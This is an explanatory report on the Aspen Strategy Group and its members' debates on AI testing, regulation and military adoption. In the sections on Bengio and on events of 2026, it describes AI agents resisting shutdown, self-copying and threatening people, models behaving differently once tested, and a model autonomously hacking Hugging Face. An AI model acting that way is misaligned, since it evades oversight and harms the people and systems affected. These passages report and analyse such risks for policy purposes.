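# The Aspen Strategy Group and its work on artificial intelligence and national security

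## What the Aspen Strategy Group is and how it works

The Aspen Strategy Group is a forum on US foreign and security policy within the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit that runs seminars and conferences and has a campus in Aspen, Colorado. Its members include former secretaries of state and defense, serving legislators, academics, business executives and journalists. Each July they meet in private for a four-day Summer Workshop on one subject, and in the autumn some of them publish signed essays about it. The group issues no joint findings, and its essay collections carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own. Artificial intelligence was the subject of the 2024 workshop and has come up at several others.

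### Origins and leadership

By its own account, the Aspen Strategy Group grew out of an annual meeting on nuclear arms control that the strategist Paul Doty began at the Aspen Institute in 1971. Much of the later history comes from one participant, the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye. In *The Origins and Culture of the Aspen Strategy Group*, Nye (2022) recalled that the Ford and Rockefeller foundations decided in the early 1980s to stop funding Doty's consortium of universities. In August 1983, Doty and the institute's president asked Nye to rescue it. Ford refused to resume funding, but Ed Deagle, a Rockefeller program officer, indicated that his foundation might support a successor that was less academic, drew on both parties and focused on policy. The group's bipartisanship was therefore partly a condition of funding and partly a response to the disputes over nuclear weapons in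 Ronald Reagan's first term.

Nye, Doty and Deagle wanted two co-chairs, each clearly identified with one party and respected by the other. They recruited Brent Scowcroft, who had been national security adviser to the Republican president Gerald Ford, and William Perry, a Pentagon under-secretary in Jimmy Carter's Democratic administration. They chose the first members from Congress on the same principle and kept out what Nye called the partisan "bomb-throwers". The group first met in August 1984, with Nye as executive director, and spent most of its time on missile silos, the MX missile and Reagan's missile defence plan.

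Nye left the post in 1993 to join the Clinton administration and later returned as co-chair. Condoleezza Rice, who was a young Soviet specialist when she took part in the group's early years, later became secretary of state and was the group's Republican co-chair by the time Nye wrote his history in August 2022. Nye died in 2025, according to executive director Anja Manuel's welcome message in the Aspen Security Forum's *2025 ASF* (2025). Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, was co-chair by July 2025, when he gave the opening remarks listed in the Aspen Security Forum's *2025 Agenda* (2025). Rice and Burns are still the co-chairs. Manuel, who has proposed a testing scheme for AI models, runs the group with its director, Niamh King.

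### From a theme to a set of essays

Each Aspen Strategy Group workshop has a theme, though the group does not state in its notices who picks it. The 2018 theme was technology and national security, and the papers came out as a book the following year. According to the group's list of publications, the themes were rapid technological change in 2023, AI in 2024 and the US-China relationship in 2025. The 2026 theme was the Western Hemisphere.

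The 2024 meeting is a fair example of the next step. According to the Aspen Strategy Group's *ASG Summer Workshop 2024* (2024), over fifty members and invited experts met from July 19 to 22 to discuss the energy and infrastructure that AI needs, changing threats, defence purchasing priorities and unmanned weapons. The nearest thing to an institutional opinion on AI is a statement in the same unsigned notice that the US government must set "forward-looking guardrails", though it does not specify any. The Aspen Strategy Group's *ASG Summer Workshop 2025* (2025) records that a group of similar size met from July 18 to 21 to discuss China, with one of several sessions on the technological rivalry.

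The group describes these discussions as off the record, which strictly means that nothing said can be used. Nye specified that the journalists in the room follow the Chatham House rule, which lets listeners use what was said but not name the speaker without permission. An argument made at Aspen can therefore appear in a column or a memo without attribution.

The group publishes its collection of papers about three months after the workshop. The 2024 collection appeared on October 16. The Aspen Strategy Group's newsletter, *The Weekly Leaf* (2025), announced an October 29 release for the 2025 collection and named twelve contributors, besides Rice, Burns and Manuel, who wrote the introduction. More than fifty people had attended, so most of them probably have no signed piece in it. Some pieces in the collections are original papers, and others have already run in newspapers and magazines.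 After the 2025 release, the group added a *Foreign Affairs* article on Taiwan by the Asia scholar Zack Cooper, which *The Weekly Leaf* described as "sparked by" the workshop. Only the author and the other participants can know how much such an article owes to the meeting.

Talks from the closed sessions are occasionally published in full. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published the group's 2026 Ernest May Lecture, a history of US policy towards Latin America and Canada, as *The 3 R’s of America’s Home Hemisphere* (2026). The lecturer remarks that most members built their careers on Europe, Asia and the Middle East.

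That lecture belongs with the newest collection, *The Future of the Americas: A New Agenda?*, which the Aspen Strategy Group's home page advertised as just released by early December 2026. Manuel describes the collection as covering trade, supply chains, energy, migration, crime and drugs, and does not mention AI. Two years after devoting a whole workshop to AI, the group had devoted its main meeting and main publication to another subject. It has no standing AI program with its own staff and agenda, and returns to the subject when a year's theme calls for it.

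Smaller activities fill some of the gap. The Aspen Strategy Group's end-of-year *The Weekly Leaf* (2025) mentions private roundtables on emerging technologies and a closed dialogue on transatlantic relations with the Munich Security Conference. The group also runs Track II dialogues, in which people from different countries talk without acting as government negotiators. Its Rising Leaders Program, a year-long course for young professionals, began in 2021 and produced papers on AI governance and other subjects in 2025.

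### The Aspen Security Forum and Aspen Digital

AI comes up more regularly at two public events with similar names. The group presents the first, the Aspen Security Forum, which began in 2010, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Tune in for Special Broadcasts from the 2026 Aspen Security Forum* (2026). The Forum and the workshop are held in the same town and month, and in 2025 the workshop opened on the Forum's last day, but they differ in most other ways. The 2026 Forum drew over 600 people in person and thousands online, according to the Aspen Strategy Group's *The Weekly Leaf* (2026), and reporters quoted its speakers by name.

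The Aspen Security Forum's *2026 Agenda* (2026) lists a session on AI's effects on safety and national security. The panelists were the Dutch justice minister, the president of the Hewlett Foundation, an Intel executive and Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official who is now a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Another session, on the spread of AI to other countries, paired Timothy Haugh, a former director of the National Security Agency, with an executive of the Emirati AI company G42. Evan Anderson, who attended the forum in 2025, wrote in the opinion newsletter *SITREP* that an appearance by OpenAI and Anthropic "mostly read as a complaint that people don't trust their products."

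Aspen Digital, a separate Aspen Institute program on technology and society, runs the annual conference described on its *Aspen Cyber Summit* site. The 2026 summit met in Washington on November 18. Aspen Digital's *2026 Agenda* (2026) lists an opening panel on protecting everything AI depends on, from power grids and chip supply to data centres and training data. An official of the Federal Communications Commission joined security executives from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and from a large electricity company. They discussed whether the government should formally class AI as critical infrastructure. This topic is narrower and more technical than most of what the Strategy Group publishes.

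| | Summer Workshop | Aspen Security Forum | Aspen Digital's Cyber Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Just over fifty members and invited experts | Several hundred guests, the press and an online audience | Security professionals, officials, the press and online viewers |
| Rules | Private; no naming of speakers without permission | On the record | On the record |
| Output on AI | Signed essays in years when the theme includes it | Recorded panels and press coverage | Recorded panels on the security of AI and other systems |
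| Recent example | Session on technological rivalry with China, July 2025 | Panel on AI, safety and national security, July 2026 | Panel on AI infrastructure, November 2026 |

These activities involve some of the same people. Neuberger contributed to the 2025 collection, then spoke at the Forum in July 2026 and at the Cyber Summit in November, where she and Haugh discussed investment in AI and quantum computing.

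### The claim to be nonpartisan

The group calls itself "resolutely nonpartisan", but in July 2025 the Trump administration publicly rejected that description. The Pentagon withdrew all its senior speakers the day before the Forum opened (Axios, *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum*, 2025). Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it withdrew because the organisers' "values do not align with the values of the DoD". The press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, accused the Forum of promoting "the evil of globalism" and hatred of the president, and objected to its inviting former officials she called "architects of chaos abroad and failure at home". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon pulls speakers from Aspen Security Forum day before event* (2025) reports that Just the News, the site that broke the story, traced the decision to speakers from the Biden administration who had criticised Donald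 Trump. The organisers replied that they had invited senior administration officials, several at cabinet level, that they would miss the Pentagon, and that the invitations remained open.

The withdrawal removed much of the Forum's military participation. The Aspen Times, in *‘Globalism’ prompts Pentagon to withdraw senior military officials from Aspen Security Forum*, listed the navy secretary, John Phelan, and the commanders of US forces in the Indo-Pacific and of special operations among the absentees. The heads of two intelligence agencies and of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, also dropped out. Air Force Times reported in *Pentagon yanks speakers from Aspen Security Forum, blasts its values* (2025) that the cancelled speakers' subjects included AI and national security.

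The Pentagon's case is weak if read as a charge of party bias. Pentagon leaders had spoken at the Forum since 2010, including during Trump's first term. The 2025 program still included three people who had served in that first administration, among them former defense secretary Mark Esper. Fox News reported in *Hegseth abruptly pulls Pentagon officials from 'globalist' Aspen conference* that two serving Trump envoys were also due to appear.

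Jon Kelly, who chairs the Republican party in the county around Aspen, made a better argument when he told The Aspen Times that the Forum and the institute hold "a very specific view of global relations", usually called liberal internationalism. Anderson thought the withdrawal hurt the Pentagon more than it hurt the Forum, but he too granted that the Forum had promoted policies one could call globalist. Nye's account of the founding lends some support to Kelly's argument. A group that picks people who are respected by both parties will contain Republicans and Democrats, but few who reject the alliances and trade arrangements that officials of both parties built. In 1984, balancing the parties was close to balancing outlooks, but it no longer is, because the deepest disagreement over foreign policy now exists within the Republican party as well as between the parties.

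Relations had partly recovered a year later. The Aspen Security Forum's recap, *2026 ASF* (2026), shows that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke on tariffs and export controls, the government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. The agenda also included Thomas Dans, chairman of the US Arctic Research Commission, and Robert Lighthizer, who chairs an advisory board to the Pentagon. It did not include any serving Pentagon leaders or Jarrod Agen, a White House energy official who had featured in an earlier announcement in the Aspen Strategy Group's *The Weekly Leaf*. Three of the people the Pentagon had pulled out in 2025 came back, though all had since left their posts: Phelan, the former special operations commander Bryan Fenton, and Trey Whitworth, who had run the agency that analyses satellite imagery. Whitworth moderated a talk on a new book about Project Maven, the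 Pentagon's best-known AI program.

The Forum will meet in Napa, California, instead of Aspen in July 2027. Mertz (2026), in *Aspen Security Forum will not return to Aspen in 2027*, attributes the move to a six-month closure of the local airport.

### Supporters and business ties

The group's independence from donors is harder to judge than its balance between parties. The Aspen Strategy Group publishes a list of supporters that includes Bank of America, Chevron, McKinsey, the Rockefeller Foundation, the Walton Family Foundation and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. The list also includes several wealthy individuals, such as the investor David Rubenstein, who is a member of the group. It does not include any developer of leading AI models. An older list, the Aspen Institute's *Aspen Strategy Group Supporters*, also included Microsoft and the arms maker Lockheed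 Martin.

Neither list gives amounts, so a reader cannot tell a token gift from one that pays for a workshop. The group's parent body, the Aspen Institute (2024), sorted its 2023 donors into bands by size. Amazon was in the top band, $1 million or more, but it gave to the institute, and the list doesn't show whether any of that money reached the Strategy Group. Aspen Digital says on its page *Our Funders* that it keeps full editorial control, and it names a few projects for which it takes money only from foundations.

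The Aspen Strategy Group's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff to disclose any conflict to the senior managers and then stay out of all conversations and decisions about the party concerned. Its examples include a staff member whose consulting client might become a sponsor, and one whose client wants to speak at an event or become a member. Such cases could realistically arise, because Manuel is a principal of Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, a consulting firm that also bears the name of her co-chair Rice. Manuel is also one of the three managers who receive the disclosures, so she would report any conflict of her own to herself and two people who work under her.

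The larger gap is that the policy covers only staff, not members, co-chairs or essay writers, many of whom have money at stake in the policies they discuss. Esper is a partner in the venture capital firm Red Cell Partners. Chris Brose, another member, is president of Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons for the US military and stands to gain if the Pentagon buys them faster. Neuberger's firm invests in AI companies. People in such jobs are also worth inviting because they know the technology first-hand. The Forum's agenda listed most of these jobs beside the speakers' names, which is useful, but readers can't tell from a job title what a speaker owns or which clients pay the speaker's firm.

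### What outsiders can check

Anyone can look up a workshop's dates, theme, session headings and resulting essays. But unlike the Forum and the Cyber Summit, the workshops are not recorded, so nobody outside the room can establish who argued for what, which proposals met with general disbelief, or whether an official acted differently afterward.

Nye thought this last effect was the point of the group and ranked it above its books and reports. He recalled that one high official announced he had changed his mind about Reagan's missile defence plan. Another, who was responsible for policy in Afghanistan, told the group he had learned more in its week of discussion than from all his Pentagon briefings. Nye named neither man. The stories may well be true, but they are a founder's recollections, and the privacy that encouraged such candour makes them impossible to confirm.

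A weaker test of the group's influence is to check whether a dated proposal from one of its signed, published essays later appears in law or policy. A match would show that the author and the government came to agree, but it would be little evidence of the workshop's effect, because people like Neuberger and Haugh make their case in many places each year. Nye also noted that many early participants went on to serve in Republican and Democratic administrations. Their appointments are on the public record, but they are weak evidence of the group's influence because it picked people who were already likely candidates for such posts.

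## The case for government safeguards on dangerous AI

In the 2024 Financial Times article *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*, Anja Manuel proposed that governments require safety tests for the largest AI models and exempt smaller ones. She was most concerned about severe harm to national security. The article also appears in *Intelligent Defense* (2024), the Aspen Strategy Group's collection from that summer's workshop on AI.

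Manuel compares AI with medicine. In the nineteenth century, many thousands of people died from unsafe remedies sold by charlatans, and the United States and Europe gradually responded with safety laws and agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies can no longer sell a new drug without testing it thoroughly, and Manuel asks why AI should be different. She concedes that an "FDA for AI" may be a "blunt metaphor", a phrase she takes from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group.

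### How far the drug comparison holds

The value of a testing law depends on what happens to a model that fails and on who runs the tests. The comparison with drugs implies that the regulator can veto a model that fails. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define drug-style "approval regulation" as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The power to require tests and the power to withhold approval reinforce each other, because firms test carefully when they need approval, and the regulator can judge a product when it has set the rules for testing. A duty to test is much weaker without a veto. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took this weaker approach, requiring developers to report certain test results but not to wait for permission. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

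Carpenter and Ezell then check whether AI meets the conditions that make drug approval workable and find several gaps. A drug is a fixed molecule, but customers can change an AI model after release by training it further or connecting it to other software, and it is unclear when the altered version counts as a new product that needs a new test. Regulators also know where to look for most of the harm a drug can do. They have measured liver damage for decades, for instance, and can estimate its probability. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Regulators' stress tests of banks before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well in a test but differently afterwards.

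Another difficulty is that a check just before release may come too late. Unlike a drug that fails its trials and stays unreleased, a dangerous AI model could be stolen while its developer is still working on it.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI, and some of their evidence supports Manuel's version. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and training them uses so much computing power that data-centre operators can detect it. A regulator could therefore find the companies it needs to watch, at least until cheaper training methods let smaller companies catch up.

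The regulator would still need enough staff. US agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and even the FDA has trouble enforcing its demands once a drug is on sale. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise argues that a testing requirement would have force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, could keep up with every release. The institute adds that, with only about five leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from scratch.

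Testing may also need to be backed by liability law. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) built an economic model of AI whose harms are highly uncertain and found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing would produce the best outcome for society. Combining mandatory testing with liability for harm came close when tests were cheap. The result is theoretical, but it makes intuitive sense, because a developer that must pay for damage has a reason to look for dangers the official tests leave out.

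Opponents reply that requiring approval causes deaths. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, gives the example of the beta blocker propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. The newsletter cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. This is a good argument against slow approval of every AI product, but a weaker one against testing a handful of models. A company can keep selling its previous model during a short delay, while a patient waiting for a new kind of drug may have no substitute.

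### Bengio's four threats

Tests for national security risks deal mainly with people who would misuse AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award, thought governments had a wider problem. His paper *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. He reported in 2024 that many leading researchers thought AGI might be a few years or a decade away.

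Bengio paid particular attention to AI that can do AI research. Training a model takes tens of thousands of chips, which the developer can then use to run many copies of it at once, equivalent to hundreds of thousands of automated workers. Some experts thought these workers could take AI from human level to far beyond it in a few months to a few years. Bengio sorted the resulting threats into four kinds.

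- **Hostile use.** Enemies could use AI for cyberattacks or to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI had rated its o1 model, which it revealed in September 2024, a "medium" risk for such weapons, the highest level at which its policy allowed release.
- **Damage to democracy.** Bengio cited an experiment in which GPT-4 was substantially more persuasive than human opponents when it had access to the other person's Facebook page. He expected further training to increase this ability.
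- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controls the first superhuman AI could use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop anyone else from building one. Democracy has relied on the fact that no single person can easily defeat a majority able to communicate and organise, and Bengio feared that such AI would end this.
- **Loss of human control.** An AI agent pursuing almost any long-term goal has a better chance of success if nobody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to copy itself to other computers, win people over or threaten them, and eventually do without them. Nobody needs to have given it a hostile goal.

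Bengio did not claim to know how likely the last of these was. He cited a survey of nearly 3,000 published machine-learning researchers, in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. These figures measure the researchers' concern and are not a forecast with a track record.

His main policy argument is that a remedy for one threat can make the others worse. A country that races to build AGI before its adversaries may protect itself from hostile use, but the race also encourages carelessness, which makes loss of control more likely, and gives great power to whoever wins. Sharing research involves a similar trade-off. Everyone is safer if scientists share ways of evaluating risk, but an AI system that is better at predicting harm is also more capable, and sharing advances in capability increases all four threats.

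Bengio proposed pursuing four remedies together. First, he wanted large and urgent investment in AI with safety guarantees that would still hold at AGI level, some of it through nonprofits free of commercial conflicts. Second, he wanted governments to have visibility into and control over frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose models. He thought regulation might be enough, but he also suggested a partnership in which companies do their most advanced work under government security and sell safe products based on it. Third, he wanted multilateral governance, including treaties and a network of nonprofit laboratories in different countries, so that no person, company or government could use the technology against everyone else. Fourth, he wanted a way to verify treaties. No reliable method existed, but he thought engineers might build one into AI chips, which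 come from a small number of suppliers.

The second remedy is the weak point, because a government that controls frontier AI holds the kind of concentrated power that Bengio warns about. He mentions the possibility of a "self-coup", in which leaders use that power to stay in office. His answer is multilateral governance, but that depends on verification technology that nobody had. Governments could adopt the second remedy soonest, but it is risky without the remedies that would take longest.

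### Other calls for faster action

Joseph Nye argued for urgency on grounds that did not depend on AGI. In *Artificial intelligence and national security*, which the Oman Observer reprinted, he cited a RAND estimate that someone could recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine can cost over $1 billion to develop. Countries banned biological weapons in 1972, when most experts thought such weapons would also harm the attacker. Nye feared that synthetic biology might change this by making it possible to target one group, and that terrorists might not care whom they killed. He also noted that more than ten years of United Nations talks had not produced a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

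Nye found some encouragement in the nuclear precedent. Countries agreed on a non-proliferation treaty in 1968, and the main nuclear suppliers agreed to restrain sensitive exports in 1978, during the Cold War. Speaking for himself rather than the group, Nye wrote that if the 2024 workshop had one major conclusion, it was that "governments need to pick up their pace."

Jason Matheny, then president of the research organisation RAND, had called for regulation a year earlier. His Washington Post article of August 2023, "Here's a Simple Way to Regulate Powerful AI Models", is among the participants' writings in the Aspen Strategy Group's *Rapid Technological Change and Its Impact on U.S. National Security Strategy* (2023). Carpenter and Ezell classify a 2023 proposal by Matheny as explicit licensing, in which a company needs permission to develop a model, release it or run a large data centre.

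Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, wrote his piece in the 2024 collection about deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of people. Bengio also lists them among the threats to democracy. Deepfakes need a different kind of law from the one Manuel proposed, because the harm usually comes from how someone uses a fake, and even quite ordinary models can make one.

### Objections from Allison and Marcus

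Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, left the same workshop with 50 pages of notes and much less confidence in any remedy. He wrote in *The National Insecurity of AI* that no one knows the likelihood of the extreme risks from AI-assisted bioweapons and from AGI that could threaten human survival, or what to do about them. He called these risks frightening but recalled that brilliant, frightened people had misjudged the atomic bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, advised President Truman to share control of the bomb with Britain and Stalin's Soviet Union. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on governments to abolish war. American leaders chose deterrence instead, and Allison credits decades of patient statecraft with keeping the peace.

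His point about ignorance counts against some safeguards more than others. A regulator with a veto has to decide how much danger is too much, and Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone can attach reliable probabilities to AI's worst outcomes. But ignorance is a good reason to require tests and disclosure. In *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024), the AI Now Institute argues that the FDA is a useful model partly because it makes companies produce information that would otherwise not exist. On this view, governments should start testing before they know how serious the risks are, because they may never find out otherwise.

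Events have also reduced the ignorance a little. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose cyber capabilities *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls unprecedented. Bullock writes that Trump administration officials had dismissed such risks for months and then changed their tone. That summer an OpenAI model, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. AI can now attack computer systems well, and at least one model has done so outside its developer's control. Neither event is much evidence about the chance of an engineered epidemic or human extinction, so Allison's statement still holds for those risks.

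Allison was more scornful about nationalising AI companies, which he called "sheer fantasy". Governments invented and owned nuclear weapons, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and employ the people who understand them. Americans trusted their government after the Second World War and no longer do, and politicians depend on donations from wealthy people and companies. Bengio also thought nationalisation unlikely, so the two men disagree more about how much the American government should attempt than about what it would do.

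Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, raised a different doubt in an August 2023 essay, "What if Generative AI Turned Out to Be a Dud?", which the group also lists among that year's writings. If the technology disappointed, elaborate safeguards would have little to guard against. In terms of capability, generative AI was not a dud. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed discoveries in cryptography that led the National Security Agency to urge "immediate" upgrades to encryption standards. Marcus was not arguing against all regulation, however. Carpenter and Ezell quote him telling Congress in 2023 that it should create "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI".

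### A Los Alamos or a larger Energy Department

In the 2024 collection, David Ignatius and Bengio each looked for a role for government between regulating companies and owning them. Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, called his piece "No Manhattan Project for AI, but Maybe a Los Alamos", referring to the wartime program that built the atomic bomb and the secret New Mexico laboratory where its scientists designed the weapon. Under his analogy, the industry would stay in private hands and the government would have a secure place to work with leading scientists. Bengio similarly suggested a partnership under government security.

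In "Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa", Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, favoured a larger role for his old department. His idea overlaps with Ignatius's, since Los Alamos is now one of the department's laboratories. The department also runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and looks after the US nuclear stockpile, so it employs people who can judge whether a model reveals weapons secrets, which a private auditor without security clearance can't do. Poneman would build on an existing institution, while Ignatius's analogy suggests a new one with a single mission.

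Allison's charge of fantasy largely does not apply to either idea, and both could supply the skilled testers that the Institute for Security and Technology says a testing regime needs. But expertise alone would not let the government stop a release. A public laboratory would also have to compete for staff with the companies, which Allison observed already employ the people who know most about AI.

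### Testing in December 2026

Manuel's emphasis had shifted by July 2026. In a Bloomberg interview at the Aspen Security Forum, she warned that the world was entering an era of "extreme cyberwarfare enabled by AI", according to CISAC's *Entering Era with 'Extreme Cyberwarfare Enabled by AI'*. She is affiliated with CISAC, a Stanford security centre. She also said that open models such as China's DeepSeek, which anyone can download, were "nearly as good" as Mythos. If she is right, her 2024 proposal would protect the United States less than it seemed to then. A US law could make Anthropic test a model before release, but Washington could not make a Chinese developer do the same or recall copies already downloaded. Tests of American models would still give the government some warning of what attackers might soon be able to do.

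For now, US developers' federal commitments on outside checks are voluntary. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that called for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no enforcement mechanism and that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Duball traces the push for the accord to the Hugging Face hack. He also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months earlier, and that executives had asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. A legal duty would be meant to counter that sort of commercial pressure.

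On December 3 the signatories agreed to a set of deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have held a review by an independent board committee by the same date. The White House says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies will also hire their own auditors, whereas a drug company must satisfy a regulator it did not choose.

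Some developers have asked for more safeguards. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted Congress to require independent tests for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. Such a law would apply to Anthropic itself, but a large company can afford to comply more easily than a new competitor.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

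| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Lori Trahan, Democrat |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Rules for release | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

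The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing the problems with the drug comparison. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would help with models that are dangerous before they leave the laboratory. The act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and this mix of testing and liability is close to what Guerreiro and colleagues favour. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight, which could stop the fully automated AI research that worried Bengio. The MONITOR Act is closer to ordinary drug licensing. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so Washington may already be closer to pre-release approval than the voluntary accord suggests.

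There is no evidence that Manuel's article or the workshop led to any of these bills. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff credits four years of conversations with experts, companies and researchers. The Hugging Face hack had already prompted a separate House bill in July. That bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

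Allison predicted in 2024 that, without a major catastrophe, Washington would be no better at limiting AI than it had been at limiting social media. He has been right so far on legislation. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump could veto a bill, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. The act would give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a model almost as soon as it passed, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if it passed in January 2027, it would not be fully in force until the middle of 2028.

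## The case for adopting AI faster than rivals

Other contributors to the group's collections worried more about Americans failing to use AI than about what AI might do. Private companies develop AI and sell it widely, and rivals can copy much of it, so no country can count on a long technical lead. The advantage then goes to whichever country first reorganises its armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses around the technology. That takes years of practice, and a country that starts late may not find out how far behind it is until a war begins.

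Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, argued for faster adoption in July 2025 on the Aspen Security Forum panel *Cracking the Code*. He described three contests with China: to build the most advanced models, to get the rest of the world to use American AI, and to adopt AI at home. He said the United States could win the first two and still face a "strategic surprise" if its own agencies adopted AI too slowly.

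### The question in 2019

The group took up this problem at its August 2018 workshop. In the *Introduction* to the workshop's book of papers, Burns, Nye and Rice (2019) wrote that the US government needed AI, quantum computing and biotechnology to compete with China, but private companies and research laboratories were doing most of the development. They asked how to revive the cooperation among government, business and universities that had given the country its technological lead, and whether the United States would lose its place as the world's strongest military power if it responded slowly.

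The former defense secretary Ash Carter (2019), in a lecture printed in *Technology and National Security*, addressed the broader question of how to shape disruptive technology for the public good. The Aspen Strategy Group's page for the book also lists Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Jason Matheny, who later proposed licences for developers of powerful AI, as authors.

AI was one of several technologies in the 2019 volume. The later essays are more specific, and most propose changes to how the Pentagon buys and uses machines.

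### Many cheap drones instead of a few costly platforms

Anduril president Chris Brose wrote the most radical proposal after the 2023 workshop. His *Moneyball Military* (2023) called the American system for producing military power "systemically broken". He argued that it had spent trillions of dollars over two decades and responded late and inadequately to China's military transformation. He wanted the United States to buy large numbers of small, cheap, autonomous systems instead of a few large, crewed ships and aircraft. An enemy can cripple a small fleet with a few accurate shots, but it has to find and destroy thousands of drones one at a time, and factories can replace them. Brose did not expect the Pentagon's central planners to build such a force. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the paper, he proposed a parallel defence system that would look "more like capitalist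 America".

Ukraine has shown how much cheaper drones can be. A Hoover Institution article (2024) puts the price of one American attack drone at more than $50,000, against about $500 for a Ukrainian one. In the Aspen Security Forum's *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era* (2025), the former CIA director David Petraeus recalled Ukraine's top commander telling him that his forces had used almost 7,000 drones the previous day. That many drones would cost about $3.5 million at the Ukrainian price and about $350 million at the American one. The American model would have to be far better to justify a price a hundred times higher, though it may well fly further or resist jamming better.

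Mark Esper, the former defense secretary, focused on how the Pentagon buys and tests equipment. In Military Times' *America's Future Advantage Depends on Quick Adoption of Advanced Tech* (2024), he recalled that when he led a platoon, it took a couple of infantrymen to destroy a tank, at a range of at most 3,750 metres. A drone can now do it from much further away and at lower cost. He wanted the Pentagon to adopt commercial standards wherever possible, gather its data in one place, test prototypes more aggressively, and deploy systems it needs before it is 100 per cent confident in them. Deploying early makes more sense for software than for a ship, because engineers can correct software in the field. Esper noted that Ukraine rewrites its drones' software as Russian tactics change, while many American weapons are "trapped in time" by their hardware.

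Petraeus and the former army officer Andy Yakulis contributed "Ukraine's Lessons for the Pentagon" to the 2024 collection. In an interview that November, *A Conversation with General David H. Petraeus on Strategic Military Leadership* (Pak and Arredondo, 2024), Petraeus held up Ukraine's innovations as a model for future wars. Since then he has stressed organisation most. He told the Forum in 2025 that Ukraine had created a separate unmanned systems force beside its army, navy and air force, and had given every company a drone platoon and every battalion a drone company. In CBS News' *Ex-CIA director David Petraeus says U.S. needs to learn "whole new concept of warfare" from Ukraine*, he mocked Western armies that give 50 drones to an armoured battalion and call it innovation. He would replace the armoured battalion with a drone battalion. Brose's parallel purchasing system would not be enough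 for Petraeus unless the army also changed its units, training and doctrine.

Drones have been effective in Ukraine. CSIS's *Lessons from the Ukraine Conflict* cites a NATO estimate that they account for more than 65 per cent of destroyed Russian tanks. It is less clear how effective they would be in other wars. In The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A*, the defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn says small drones have transformed close combat but warns against drawing the wrong lessons. Cheap drones need well-trained operators, and their radios interfere with one another, so an army can't deliver as much fire with them as with some other weapons. Better radios would help, but they cost more.

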